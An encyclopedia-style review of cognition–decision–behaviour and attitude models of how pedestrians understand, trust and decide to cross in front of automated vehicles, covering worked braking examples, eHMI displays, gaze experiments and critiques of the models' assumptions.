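# Cognition–decision–behaviour models of how road users respond to automated vehicles

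## What happens when a pedestrian meets a driverless vehicle

A cognition–decision–behaviour model describes the psychological steps between noticing a vehicle and either walking in front of it or staying at the kerb. Hailong Liu and colleagues built the model of that name (the CDB model) for encounters with automated vehicles (AVs), which a computer system drives, with or without people on board. They propose a fixed order in which a pedestrian understands the vehicle's intention, predicts how it will move, feels safe or unsafe, decides, and then walks. Other researchers put trust at the start or leave out most of these steps.

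Driverless vehicles already run on public roads in the United States, where Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed residents who meet them for *It's just another car driving* (2025). Research has grown too. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) analysed 620 publications on a single part of the subject, the lights and displays an AV might use to signal to people outside it.

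### One encounter in numbers

Suppose an AV travelling at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second) is 30 metres from an unmarked crossing, where no stripes or signals give pedestrians priority. If it keeps its speed, it reaches the crossing in 3.6 seconds. To stop there, it must brake steadily at about 1.2 m/s² (its speed squared divided by twice the distance). This is gentle braking and takes 7.2 seconds.

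| Seconds from now | Distance left at constant speed | Distance left if braking | Speed if braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 m | 30 m | 30 km/h |
| 1 | 21.7 m | 22.2 m | 26 km/h |
| 2 | 13.3 m | 15.6 m | 22 km/h |
| 3 | 5.0 m | 10.2 m | 17 km/h |

After a full second the two cases differ by half a metre and about 4 km/h, which gives a pedestrian at the kerb little evidence to tell them apart. Waiting for a better view leaves less time to cross. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, cite a mean walking speed of 1.49 m/s at zebra crossings, so a lane 3.5 metres wide takes about 2.3 seconds to cross. With a gap of 3.6 seconds, a pedestrian who steps out at once clears the lane with over a second to spare even if the AV never slows. One who watches for a second first has about a quarter of a second left. The same survey reports accepted gaps of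 2 to 7 seconds for Germans and 2 to 8 seconds for Indians, so some people would take a 3.6-second gap and others would refuse it.

### What motion and gestures convey

Markkula and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Issues in Ergonomics Science*, distinguish two kinds of communication between road users. Implicit communication is behaviour that affects a road user's own movement or perception and that others can also read as a signal. The standard example is slowing down to give way. Explicit communication is a signal that does not affect the sender's own movement or perception, such as a hand wave, a horn or flashing headlights. Neither definition depends on whether the signal was intentional.

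Under these definitions, a driver's glance is implicit because looking is how the driver perceives, but *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) classes eye contact as explicit, along with gestures. The difference matters for AVs because their sensors usually don't turn visibly towards what they detect. Markkula and colleagues point out that this leaves movement as such a vehicle's only implicit signal.

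The vehicle's movement gives pedestrians kinematic cues: its distance, speed and braking. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) summarises research finding that pedestrians rely more on distance than on time to arrival. This can mislead them. A car 50 metres away at 50 km/h looks safer to walk in front of than a closer, slower car that would also arrive in 3.6 seconds, but it would have to brake harder, at 1.9 m/s², to stop in time.

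Explicit signals are rare on ordinary streets. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) observed 701 encounters at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich for *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*. Fewer than 1% of drivers sounded the horn or flashed their lights, and about 4% made a hand gesture. About half of the pedestrians questioned in Leeds and Athens just after crossing said they had used no information from the driver.

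*Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) found that 66% of respondents said they look for the driver's eyes. The researchers then tested whether this was possible by showing people photographs of a car at distances from 5 to 30 metres in nine lighting conditions. In 91% of answers at 15 metres, viewers said they could not see where the driver was looking. In about nine out of ten answers at 25 metres, they said they could not tell whether anyone was at the wheel. A pedestrian who decides immediately in the 30-metre encounter therefore probably does not know whether the vehicle has a driver.

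AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that in most situations pedestrians base their decision solely on the vehicle's motion. That seems too strong for pedestrians who hesitate, because a braking car is 10 metres away after three seconds, and at that distance about four in ten answers about whether there was a driver were definite. Those answers were also based on photographs on a screen, which are a poor substitute for a moving car.

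Drivers and pedestrians seem to gesture more when movement alone does not make clear who will go first. Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, analysed driving videos in which drivers yielded to pedestrians, and found more gestures in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones. Drivers gestured to settle who should go first, while pedestrians gestured mainly to say thank you. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, likewise report that explicit cues become more frequent as the two parties get closer. Lee and colleagues had warned that their sites, with speed limits around 50 km/h, might provide little evidence about slow shared spaces or standoffs in which each side waits for the other.

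### What goes missing, and what a display can add

*Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe, 2021) tested 32 people in an underground car park at Toyota Stadium in Japan. Participants strongly agreed that the car's intention was easy to understand in 59.4% of trials with a visible driver, but in only 22.5% with an apparently driverless car. However, the visible driver was a dummy at a false steering wheel that waved participants across after stopping, which only about 4% of drivers did on the streets that Lee and colleagues observed. The drop therefore reflects the loss of the wave at least as much as the loss of the driver, and a wave is unusually useful at car-park speeds, which averaged about 4 km/h.

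The proposed replacement is an external human–machine interface (eHMI), a display, light or loudspeaker on the outside of the vehicle. It is explicit communication by the definitions above. *Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) classifies 70 designs along 18 dimensions. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (Rouchitsas and Alm, 2019) describes prototypes such as strips of light along the windscreen, text panels reading "Waiting for you to cross", animations projected onto the road, headlights that act as eyes and a grille that lights up in a smile. Others use speech, music or a vibrating phone.

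An eHMI can indicate that a computer is driving, that the vehicle is about to yield or pull away, or that its sensors have detected the pedestrian. It can also give advice, such as "safe to cross". Rouchitsas and Alm argue against advice because two people who see the same sign may need to act differently. Lee and Domeyer note that guidance from the International Organization for Standardization also opposes giving advice, and recommends that messages be few and never contradict the vehicle's motion. The guidance does not settle whether vehicles need eHMIs at all.

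Researchers disagree about whether automated vehicles (AVs) need external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs), such as displays that signal to pedestrians. Some trials find that pedestrians decide to cross sooner when a vehicle has a display, but critics worry that people will rely on it too much. De Winter and Dodou survey the arguments against eHMIs, including the argument that vehicle motion already dominates these encounters, so there is no "social interaction void" to fill. Companies have also taken different approaches. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch report that Waymo has trialled a display dome on the roof and that Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that mark automated driving, while most publicly documented AVs in China appear to have no eHMI.

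### Intention, behaviour, feeling and decision

A vehicle's "intention" is shorthand for the manoeuvre its control system is carrying out, such as giving way to a pedestrian. Its behaviour is how it moves, now and over the next few seconds. The two are easily confused, but Liu and colleagues give examples in which a pedestrian understands only one of them. A pedestrian who reads "you go first" on a display knows the intention but may not know how long the vehicle will wait. Their own car displayed the Japanese word "ugokimasen", meaning that it was not going to move. A pedestrian who took this to mean the car had broken down would predict its behaviour correctly but misunderstand its intention.

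Their questionnaire has separate questions on whether the car's intention was easy to understand and whether its behaviour was easy to predict. Three more questions concern feelings: whether the car's behaviour seemed dangerous, whether the participant trusted the car, and whether crossing brought a sense of relief (closer to reassurance than to getting over a fright). The last question is about hesitation.

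How safe pedestrians feel doesn't by itself determine whether they cross. They may cross while afraid because they are late for a train, or wait while feeling safe because they have time to spare. Hesitation indicates how hard the decision was, but not what they decided. In the car park, the vehicle always stopped and the participants' task was to cross, so they could decide only when and how to walk.

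### How researchers study the encounter

Fully driverless vehicles are expensive to test around people, so many field studies use a hidden driver instead, in what are called "Wizard of Oz" trials. Liu and colleagues used a left-hand-drive Toyota in a country where drivers sit on the right, concealed the real driver behind mirror film and fitted a dummy wheel on the other side. Other teams have dressed the driver as a car seat. The vehicle and the street are real, but these trials reveal little about how people treat automated vehicles if those people assume that someone is driving. AlAdawy and colleagues cite one such study in which 80% of the pedestrians interviewed had noticed the missing driver. In a more recent one, described by Lee and Domeyer, only 18.7% of road users identified the vehicle as automated.

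Virtual reality removes the danger and lets an experimenter repeat the same vehicle approach exactly. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) covers 31 such studies, all with headsets. In 29 of them, one pedestrian encountered one vehicle at a time. In five, the AV braked on every trial, which could teach participants to step out without checking. People also take more risks when nothing can hit them, and they accept shorter gaps. Drawing on earlier reviews, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch report that results tend to favour eHMIs more clearly in virtual reality than in trials with physical vehicles. Reasons like these may explain the difference.

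Video surveys and other screen-based studies are cheaper still. Participants watch a clip or look at a picture and report whether they would cross. Researchers can test many designs quickly this way, but participants don't actually walk. In street observation, pedestrians are going about their business and the risk is real, but observers can see only outward behaviour. Lee and colleagues dropped eye contact from their checklist after a pilot because they could not tell when it had happened. Interviews on the spot help explain why pedestrians acted as they did, provided that they know their own motives.

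The measures differ as much as the methods:

- **Questionnaire ratings** capture understanding, trust or fear, usually on a five- or seven-point scale and usually after the crossing is over.
- **Gaze**, which researchers record with an eye tracker or infer from head turns, reveals where a person looked. It does not reveal what the person made of it.
- **Crossing initiation time (CIT)** is the time until the pedestrian steps into the road. Some studies start the clock when the vehicle first comes into view and others at the start of the trial.
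- **Gap acceptance** is the distance or time to the oncoming vehicle at which people are willing to go.

The choice of when to start the clock can change the CIT by more than any effect being studied. Suppose the AV in the example comes into view at 60 metres and begins to brake at 30, just as the pedestrian steps out. The CIT is 3.6 seconds if the clock starts when the vehicle comes into view and zero if it starts when the vehicle begins to brake. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch gave up on pooling results across the field partly because studies used the same label for different measures.

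The timing of the ratings is the more serious problem for the CDB model. The model describes the order of events within a few seconds, but a questionnaire collects every answer afterwards. Someone who has just crossed without trouble may infer from this that the vehicle was easy to understand. AlAdawy and colleagues suspect that the belief in eye contact arises in a similar way, when a car slows while a pedestrian is looking at the windscreen and the pedestrian concludes that the look made it slow. If ratings of understanding and trust rise together, either could have come first.

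### Why the order matters

In the earlier example, the AV is 30 metres away and braking, but the pedestrian stays on the kerb. On the CDB account, the pedestrian holds back because they have failed to understand or predict the vehicle and feel uneasy. Attitude models attribute the waiting to the trust, perceived risk and opinions about AVs that the pedestrian had before the encounter. In accumulation models, noisy visual evidence for crossing builds up over time, and the pedestrian waits because it has not yet reached the threshold for stepping out. In inference models, the pedestrian keeps re-estimating how likely the vehicle is to give way, and waits because crossing does not yet have the highest expected value. Tzigieras (2025) also describes this process of forming and updating beliefs.

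Each diagnosis calls for a different design change. If understanding comes first, the AV needs a clearer message, or someone needs to explain the message to pedestrians beforehand. If prior distrust is holding the person back, a better display may do little, and the reputation of AVs and people's experience of them need to improve instead. If the vehicle's motion provides weak evidence, the AV needs to brake harder. Twice the deceleration would slow it to 22 km/h within the first second and stop it 15 metres short of the crossing, without any display.

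## The cognition–decision–behaviour model

Liu and colleagues built the CDB model from two older theories. Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness covers how someone makes sense of a changing scene, and Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis covers how people act on the danger they feel. The main advantage of combining them is that the model can distinguish between people who behave the same way for different reasons. For example, one pedestrian may wait at the kerb because she can't tell what the vehicle is doing, while another can tell but doesn't want to take risks.

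### The stages at thirty metres

Liu, Li and colleagues set out the fullest version in *Data-Driven Causal Discovery for Pedestrians-Autonomous Personal Mobility Vehicle Interactions With eHMIs* (2025). They studied autonomous personal mobility vehicles (APMVs), which are small, slow self-driving vehicles for one person, such as automated wheelchairs. But the same stages can describe an encounter with a car, such as the earlier example of an AV that is 30 metres from the crossing, travelling at 30 km/h, and brakes steadily to stop there.

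The first stage is perception, in which the pedestrian registers where the AV is and how fast it is moving. The second is comprehension, in which the pedestrian works out the vehicle's current intention. This is still hard after one second of braking, because the car is only half a metre behind where it would be without braking. A pedestrian who can't yet tell returns to perception and keeps looking. After two seconds the car has slowed to 22 km/h, and the pedestrian concludes that it is giving way. The third stage is projection, in which the pedestrian predicts what the vehicle will do next. In this case, the prediction is that it will stop at the crossing about five seconds later.

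Comprehension and projection draw on a mental model, the pedestrian's lasting knowledge of how this kind of vehicle works. Liu and Hirayama (2023), in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, treat situation awareness as a mental model applied to the present moment. A pedestrian who knows that this kind of AV always stops fully once it has begun to slow for a person can predict the stop after two seconds, while one who doesn't know this might wonder whether the car is only slowing for a bend.

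Hazard perception is the first stage that involves feeling. The pedestrian compares the predicted movement with past experience and notices anything that looks wrong. The result is perceived risk, the degree to which the pedestrian feels threatened. The pedestrian then compares this with their target risk, the level of danger they are willing to accept. If perceived risk is lower, they take the bolder action and cross. If it is higher, they do something more careful, such as waiting. Walking changes the scene, so the process starts again from perception.

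Two people with the same understanding and the same fear can act differently if their target risks differ, as when only one of them is late.

The same example shows what comprehension adds. If the AV kept its initial speed, it would arrive in 3.6 seconds. If it braked for one second and then held its speed, it would arrive 3.1 seconds after it stopped braking. After two seconds of braking this time gap would be 2.6 seconds, and after three it would be 2.1. Crossing the lane takes about 2.3 seconds. A pedestrian who relied only on the time gap would therefore find crossing less attractive as the car braked, whereas one who understood that the car was giving way would find it more attractive with every second. After three seconds, the first pedestrian would no longer have time to cross. People do walk in front of cars that are visibly stopping, so something besides the time gap must guide them.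 On the CDB account, it is their understanding of the vehicle's intention. Accumulation models can also explain this behaviour if braking counts as evidence for crossing, so the example does not favour either kind of model.

### How trust got into the model

In *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians in Interactions with an Automated Vehicle*, Liu, Hirayama and colleagues (2020) proposed the earliest version of the model, which included situation awareness, decision and action but not feelings. Pedestrians returned to perception whenever the vehicle's intention was unclear. In the study, people met a robotic wheelchair that sometimes carried a driver and sometimes drove itself. In interviews afterwards, most participants said they had not paid much attention to the wheelchair when someone was driving it, because the driver would avoid them even if they did not understand its intentions.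 This fits poorly with a model that begins with understanding, because trust in the driver seems to have replaced understanding.

Within months, a second paper, *What Timing for an Automated Vehicle to Make Pedestrians Understand Its Driving Intentions* (Liu, Hirayama and colleagues, 2020), added hazard perception and the comparison of perceived with acceptable risk to the model. The diagram still did not include trust. In the discussion, Liu and colleagues speculated that pedestrians trust an AV less than a human driver, but left this for future work.

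The 2021 car-park study included trust in the model. As Liu and colleagues describe it, trust in the vehicle interacts with target risk and so influences how risky the encounter feels. This could mean that a trusting pedestrian accepts more danger, or that the same approaching vehicle feels less dangerous to them. The second reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of trust, since people who trust a vehicle think it is unlikely to hit them.

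The 2025 diagram keeps this interaction, but the analysis in the same paper supports a different position for trust. Liu and colleagues used causal discovery, a family of statistical methods that estimate cause-and-effect relations from measured data, and concluded that trust came mainly from understanding and predicting the APMV during the encounter. They contrast this "situational trust" with the initial trust and general tendency to trust that a person brings to the encounter. They also hypothesise, for later studies to test, that perceived risk shapes trust at first, and that trust begins to shape perceived risk once it reaches a certain level.

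Trust is therefore the least settled part of the model and the main point of dispute with attitude models. If trust comes largely from the encounter, pedestrians should trust a vehicle more when it is easier to understand. But if they already have that trust before the encounter, as the wheelchair interviews suggest they did with human drivers, understanding the vehicle may matter much less than the order of the stages implies.

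### The six questions

Liu and colleagues matched the six items of their car-park questionnaire to stages of the model. Participants answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

| Stage | What participants rate in the 2025 version |
|---|---|
| Perception | No item |
| Comprehension | Q1: the APMV's intentions were easy to understand |
| Projection | Q2: its behaviour was easy to predict |
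| Risk evaluation | Q3: crossing felt dangerous |
| | Q4: they trusted the APMV to interact safely |
| | Q5: they felt a sense of relief when crossing |
| Target risk | No item |
| Decision | Q6: they felt hesitant about whether to cross |
| Walking | No item; video gives the times before, during and after crossing |

The trust item covers only confidence that the vehicle will perform well enough to avoid a collision. Liu and colleagues chose this kind of trust from a longer list because they thought it mattered most to pedestrians. "Relief" stands for the Japanese idea of *anshin*, which they treat as highly dependent on trust.

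The most serious gap is that the questionnaire has no item for target risk. In Wilde's half of the model, people compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept (target risk), and the questionnaire measures only perceived risk. If two participants report equal danger and only one hesitates, a difference in target risk could explain it, but so could a careless answer. Researchers would need to measure separately how much danger each person was willing to accept that day, or change it, for instance by putting half of the participants under time pressure.

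Leaving out perception also matters, because a pedestrian who did not notice an important cue may well report no confusion, danger or hesitation. *Communication Interface Design for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Jiang, Zhuang and Ma, 2021) cites a finding that 76.3% of situation awareness errors were errors of perception. Q1 and Q2 also measure ease rather than accuracy, so a person who confidently misreads the vehicle scores high on comprehension.

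The wording of the questions has changed between studies, which affects what the answers mean. Q3 was about whether the car's behaviour was dangerous in the car park study, but about whether crossing felt dangerous in the APMV study. Crossing in front of a vehicle can feel dangerous because the vehicle is large or close, even when it behaves calmly. Q6 also changed, from hesitation while crossing to hesitation over the decision.

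Q4 and Q5 refer to the moment when the participant crossed the road, after the decision had been made, but in the model trust and relief come before the decision and contribute to it. Liu and colleagues reply that trust builds gradually and relief depends on it, so the answers also reflect what people felt before they stepped out. That is plausible, but someone who felt relieved on finding that the vehicle really had stopped would give the same answer. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet checked the six items against established scales for trust or perceived risk.

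### What the gaze experiments found

Measuring gaze avoids some of these difficulties. In the model, a pedestrian who doesn't understand the vehicle returns to perception, so confusion should lengthen the time spent looking. An eye tracker records this time during the encounter, so the measure doesn't rely on the pedestrian's memory.

Both 2020 papers used the same kind of robotic wheelchair, with a top speed of 1 m/s, which is slower than most people walk. In manual trials an experimenter rode it and steered with a joystick. In automated trials it was empty and followed a programmed route, while an experimenter secretly stopped it by remote control to let people pass. Participants walked from one point to another without knowing which of three routes the wheelchair would take. One route crossed their path, one came straight towards them and one avoided them. After each trial they rated how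 well they had understood the vehicle's intention.

Thirteen people in their twenties took part in the timing experiment. Liu and colleagues discarded one person's noisy gaze data and all trials in which the paths did not meet, leaving 198 manual and 204 automated trials. The medians below are for total time spent looking at the wheelchair, and the trial counts are calculated from the percentages Liu and colleagues report.

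| Rating | Manual trials | Median gaze, manual | Automated trials | Median gaze, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely did not understand | 2 | 3.2 s | 7 | 6.2 s |
| Did not understand much | 9 | 3.1 s | 39 | 4.5 s |
| Neutral | 30 | 2.8 s | 43 | 4.3 s |
| Mostly understood | 73 | 2.5 s | 90 | 3.9 s |
| Fully understood | 84 | 1.7 s | 25 | 2.2 s |

Gaze time falls as understanding rises, as the model implies. The most striking contrast, 6.2 against 3.2 seconds when participants understood nothing, is based on only seven and two trials respectively. The three middle ratings account for 84% of the automated trials, and the median drops by only 0.6 seconds across them. That drop is small compared with the spread at each rating, where the middle half of gaze times spans about three or four seconds. The clearest result in the table is that people who fully understood the empty wheelchair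 looked at it briefly.

In the earlier paper, which had ten participants, Liu and colleagues handled individual differences better by rescaling each person's gaze times around that person's average, so that people who habitually look longer would not distort the result. The correlation between gaze time and understanding was −0.53 for the automated wheelchair and −0.19 for the manual one. Six of the ten participants looked significantly longer at the automated wheelchair, and one looked at it for less time. In both papers, participant 3 lost three manual trials to an equipment fault, which suggests that the samples overlap and that the two results are probably not independent.

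Participants who looked at the wheelchair for longer were not necessarily confused. Both papers measure gaze in total seconds rather than as a share of the encounter, so someone who watches the wheelchair half the time accumulates three seconds of gaze in a six-second encounter and six seconds in a twelve-second one. The experimenter also adjusted the wheelchair's movements to each participant's position and speed, so a hesitant walker could easily have produced a longer encounter. The longer encounter might then have caused both more looking and a lower rating for understanding.

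Novelty might have had a similar effect. In the ten-person experiment, each participant met the manual wheelchair 20 times and then the automated one 20 times. An empty wheelchair is odd at first, so people may stare at it and find it hard to understand. Both reactions would fade with practice, so gaze time and understanding would be negatively correlated even if confusion did not make people look longer. Liu and colleagues concede that curiosity may have added to the gaze times, but maintain that participants looked longer when they did not understand.

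Their best defence is the contrast between the two modes. If longer encounters alone explained the result, the manual wheelchair should have shown a strong correlation too. But only 11 of the 198 manual trials in the larger experiment were rated below neutral, and a strong correlation would have been hard to find with so few confused participants.

Gaze duration was also related to fear about as closely as to understanding. Participants looked at the automated wheelchair for a median of 2.2 seconds when they felt very safe and 5.5 seconds when they felt slightly in danger. A pedestrian who understands that a vehicle will not stop will watch it closely too. So even if a long gaze reveals something about a pedestrian's state of mind, it can't show that confusion came before fear.

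Liu and colleagues concluded from the timing data that an AV should make its intention clear after a pedestrian has looked at it for between 0.5 and 6.5 seconds. The lower limit comes from the shortest gaze time that went with poor understanding. For the upper limit, they grouped the trials into half-second intervals of gaze time and found where the share with poor understanding first exceeded the 40% expected from random answers. The 204 trials were spread over about twenty intervals, so a few answers can change that limit. They warn that the results may not apply to fast cars. The 30-metre example supports this warning, because by 6.5 seconds the braking AV is about 30 centimetres from its stopping point and a message would be of little use.

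In a 2023 follow-up, Liu, Hirayama, Saiki and Murase related gaze around an APMV to situation awareness and perceived risk. Liu and colleagues later summarised the result as showing that pedestrians were more likely to perceive danger when they understood the vehicle's intentions less well. This supports a link between the two halves of the model, but the follow-up did not establish which caused which. It also raised the possibility that pedestrians trust a passenger to take over if something goes wrong, and so feel safe however badly the vehicle drives. Liu and colleagues therefore used a wheelchair with no passenger in the 2025 experiment.

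### What would count against the model

The fixed order has consequences that experiments could contradict. Any of these results would be hard to reconcile with it:

- A clearer message, with the vehicle's movement unchanged, makes the AV easier to understand but has no effect on danger, trust or hesitation.
- Good news about AVs makes people readier to cross without improving their understanding of the vehicle, and does so more strongly than a clearer message.
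- Pedestrians in a hurry report less danger than others who face the same approach. Hurry should raise target risk and leave perceived risk alone. If it lowers perceived risk, the feeling may be adapting to what the person has already decided to do.
- When an experimenter interrupts the approach, some pedestrians have already decided to cross but can't say what the vehicle intends.
- Confused pedestrians spend no greater share of the encounter looking at the vehicle than anyone else.

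An experimenter could probably produce the interrupted-approach result easily. In the 30-metre example, a pedestrian who steps out at once has time to cross whatever the AV does, so does not need to know its intention. The pedestrian still seems to have made a projection, that the car will arrive too late to matter. This would mean that people can predict without comprehending, and that the order of the stages is not fixed. The model fits best when the gap is too short to take without the vehicle's cooperation but long enough for its behaviour to become clear.

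The loop back to perception makes the model harder to refute. Suppose a study finds that people who feel safe go on to understand the vehicle better, which is the reverse of the proposed order. A defender can reply that the feeling came from one pass through the stages and the understanding from the next. Since a pass might take a fraction of a second, almost any sequence of events could fit the model. Liu and colleagues deal with this in their 2025 analysis by treating the path from perception to walking as one-way. That makes the statistics workable, but each questionnaire answer sums up an entire encounter, which presumably contained many passes. A proper test would require measuring understanding and feeling several times during a single approach.

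### How much of Endsley and Wilde the model needs

Critics of situation awareness have long complained that it is a circular explanation. John Flach argued in 1995 that investigators attribute an operator's mistake to lost situation awareness when their evidence for the loss is the mistake itself. Research on pedestrians could become circular in the same way if a researcher inferred from a pedestrian's hesitation that she had not understood the AV, and then cited her lack of understanding to explain the hesitation.

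The standard reply to the objection of circularity is that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance. Endsley's method is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the display and ask questions that have right answers. This would suit pedestrian research well. In virtual reality, an experimenter could freeze the AV at 15 metres, ask whether it is about to stop, and compare the answer with the programmed manoeuvre. The six-item questionnaire partly avoids this circularity because it has separate ratings for understanding and hesitation, but both ratings come from the same person after the same crossing, and neither can be checked against a right answer.

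The CDB model also doesn't need Endsley's full sequence. A pedestrian who misreads "ugokimasen" as a sign of a breakdown still correctly predicts that the vehicle won't move, so prediction doesn't always depend on comprehension. Some crossings also require very little prediction. *A qualitative focus groups study* (Schwartz and Gronier, 2025) cites observations at a zebra crossing without traffic lights, where 46% of pedestrians waited until the vehicles had stopped. These pedestrians only had to predict that a stationary car would remain stationary for a few seconds. The model would keep most of its practical value with the weaker claim that understanding a vehicle usually helps people to predict its behaviour, and that both make them feel safer.

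Risk homeostasis has attracted heavier criticism. Wilde argued in 1982 that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk near the level they accept, their target risk, so safety measures don't reduce accidents lastingly unless that level changes. Leonard Evans replied in 1986 that traffic accident data contradict this, and many safety researchers agree with him that riskier behaviour offsets only part of a safety gain, if any. Defenders point to cases such as a well-known trial with Munich taxis, in which drivers with anti-lock brakes seemed to offset the safety gain by driving more aggressively, and had about as many accidents as drivers without them. Defenders can also explain a lasting fall in accidents by saying that target risk fell, but that explanation fits any outcome unless someone has measured target risk independently.

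Most of this argument is about accident rates across whole populations, and the CDB model doesn't depend on it. To explain why one pedestrian crosses and another waits, the model only has to assume that each has some limit to the danger they will accept. Many theories of choice include such a threshold. However, the model did at first include a stronger claim from this argument. In the 2020 version, a pedestrian whose perceived risk is below the acceptable level will choose riskier behaviour rather than carry on as before.

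For eHMIs, a threshold alone would mean that a reassuring display lets people cross who would otherwise have waited. Under full homeostasis, pedestrians would use up the added safety by stepping out later or looking less, and the display might prevent no accidents. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours* (Hulse, 2022) notes that researchers have predicted something similar for AVs in general, with pedestrians feeling less vulnerable and so taking more risks. One result from the 2025 wheelchair study is weakly consistent with this. Participants took longest to cross when a display read "I stopped" throughout the crossing, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the message reassured them that they didn't need to hurry. However, walking slowly in front of a stationary wheelchair is not reckless, and their causal analysis did not confirm the explanation.

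### Similar models and who uses this one

Jiang and colleagues proposed a similar model in 2021. It combines Endsley's three levels with an earlier model by Palmeiro and colleagues, in which cues from the vehicle, cues from the surroundings and the pedestrian's own characteristics all influence situation awareness. Jiang and colleagues distinguish between information from the scene, such as a bright display, and expectations the pedestrian already has. They also sort design problems by stage. For example, a sign that is too small to read is a problem of perception, while an unfamiliar light pattern is a problem of comprehension.

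The model has no separate stage for feelings and no target risk. Pedestrians assess the danger as part of projection and then decide whether to cross. This makes the model simpler and avoids the dispute over Wilde's theory of target risk. However, the model has more difficulty explaining why a pedestrian who fully understands the automated vehicle and expects it to stop still refuses to cross.

The main users of the CDB model so far are Liu and his collaborators, who have applied it to a car in a car park and to wheelchairs indoors. Liu and Hirayama wrote in 2023 that causal discovery had verified the process. Schwartz and Gronier, who were not involved in that research, summarise the model in their review of earlier work. They also describe a five-phase account in which both parties assess the road, the pedestrian indicates a wish to cross, each party detects the other, each assesses the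 situation, and each chooses a strategy. The pedestrian in that account sends signals as well as receiving them, whereas in the CDB model a pedestrian can influence the vehicle only by acting and then repeating the loop. Liu and colleagues left this repetition out when they tested the model.

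## Models in which trust and attitude come before the encounter

Attitude models start with the experiences and beliefs pedestrians have before they encounter an AV. A person may have read about a fatal crash, ridden in a robotaxi or crossed thousands of streets where cars stopped. These experiences should matter most when the vehicle's movement is ambiguous. In the 30-metre example, the first second of braking reveals very little, so someone who steps out within that second relies mostly on what they already believe about such vehicles. Liu and colleagues' wheelchair interviews suggest that people rely on prior beliefs with human drivers too.

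*Investigating pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* distinguishes situational trust, dispositional trust (a general readiness to trust) and learned trust (from experience and knowledge). Attitude models rely mainly on the last two. Trust overlaps with understanding, though. The scale in *Development of a measurement instrument for pedestrians' initial trust* (2024) counts familiarity and perceived predictability as parts of initial trust.

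### The same car, different beliefs

The best evidence for these models comes from experiments that changed people's beliefs about a vehicle but not how it moved. Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy bias*, showed 1,133 people in British Columbia eight clips of pedestrians at crosswalks without signals. All the clips showed ordinary cars, but the researchers told each participant that the cars in four clips, picked at random, were self-driving. On average, people rated the same crossing as slightly less safe and comfortable for the pedestrian when they thought a computer was driving. To make up the difference in comfort, a self-driving car would have to leave an extra 0.4 seconds between the pedestrian clearing its path and its own arrival.

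People differed widely around that average. The label made the crossing seem worse by the equivalent of a second or more for 41% of participants, and better by as much for 34%. Those shares are probably too high, because eight clips give a very rough measure of one person's bias, and the typical error in an individual score was nearly as large as the spread between people.

Vlakveld, van der Kint and Hagenzieker (2020), in *Cyclists' intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections*, tried to change cyclists' opinions of AVs instead of changing labels. They divided 1,009 Dutch cyclists into groups that watched a one-minute video about AVs. The positive version stressed the benefits for road safety, and the negative one stressed that the technology was far from perfect and had already killed a vulnerable road user. Participants then watched animated clips of a car approaching an intersection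 where the cyclist had right of way. Each clip stopped before the car or the cyclist had slowed, and participants said what they would do and what they expected the car to do.

Across all the cars, 36% of responses after the negative video were to slow down, against 29% after the positive one. The share expecting the car to slow was 75% after the negative video and 82% after the positive one. The videos barely changed how people responded to conventional cars. For an automated car without a display, the gap between the two videos was about ten percentage points on both questions.

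A minute of good or bad publicity can change what people intend to do, but it also changed what they predicted. The CDB model allows for the change in prediction, since a pedestrian's mental model of AVs feeds into it. The experiment can't show whether intention or prediction changed first, because participants answered both questions after each clip, starting with their own action. A message on the car had a larger effect than the videos. When the automated car displayed a green "GO", whose meaning participants had learned beforehand, the share who said they would slow fell from 41% to 24%. The result that would count most against the CDB model is good news about AVs having a larger effect than a clearer message, and the experiment found the opposite.

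One finding does favour attitude models. In 15% of encounters with the automated car without a display, participants said they would slow down even though they expected the car to slow too, so their prediction alone did not determine their response. Low trust could explain the extra caution, but so could a low target risk or a wish to be polite.

### The theory of planned behaviour

Most attitude models of crossing extend Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which he set out in 1991. Its central claim is that people's actions follow largely from their intentions, and that an intention has three sources:

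- **Attitude** is how favourably a person views the action.
- **Subjective norm** is the social pressure a person feels to do it or not to do it.
- **Perceived behavioural control** is how easy the action seems and how far it seems to be up to the person.

A pedestrian facing an AV might think that crossing now would save time, that her friends would call it reckless, and that she could easily get across. Researchers usually score these three beliefs with a questionnaire, treat her intention to cross as a weighted sum of the scores, and estimate the weights from the responses.

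In *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025) added four influences on these sources: perceived safety, trust, understanding, and compatibility, meaning how well AVs would fit existing roads and crossing habits. They also replaced the subjective norm, or other people's opinions, which had made no significant difference in an earlier version of the model, with "social information", the influence of what other pedestrians are doing. This suits the setting, since people waiting to cross are more likely to copy those beside them than to consider what their family would think.

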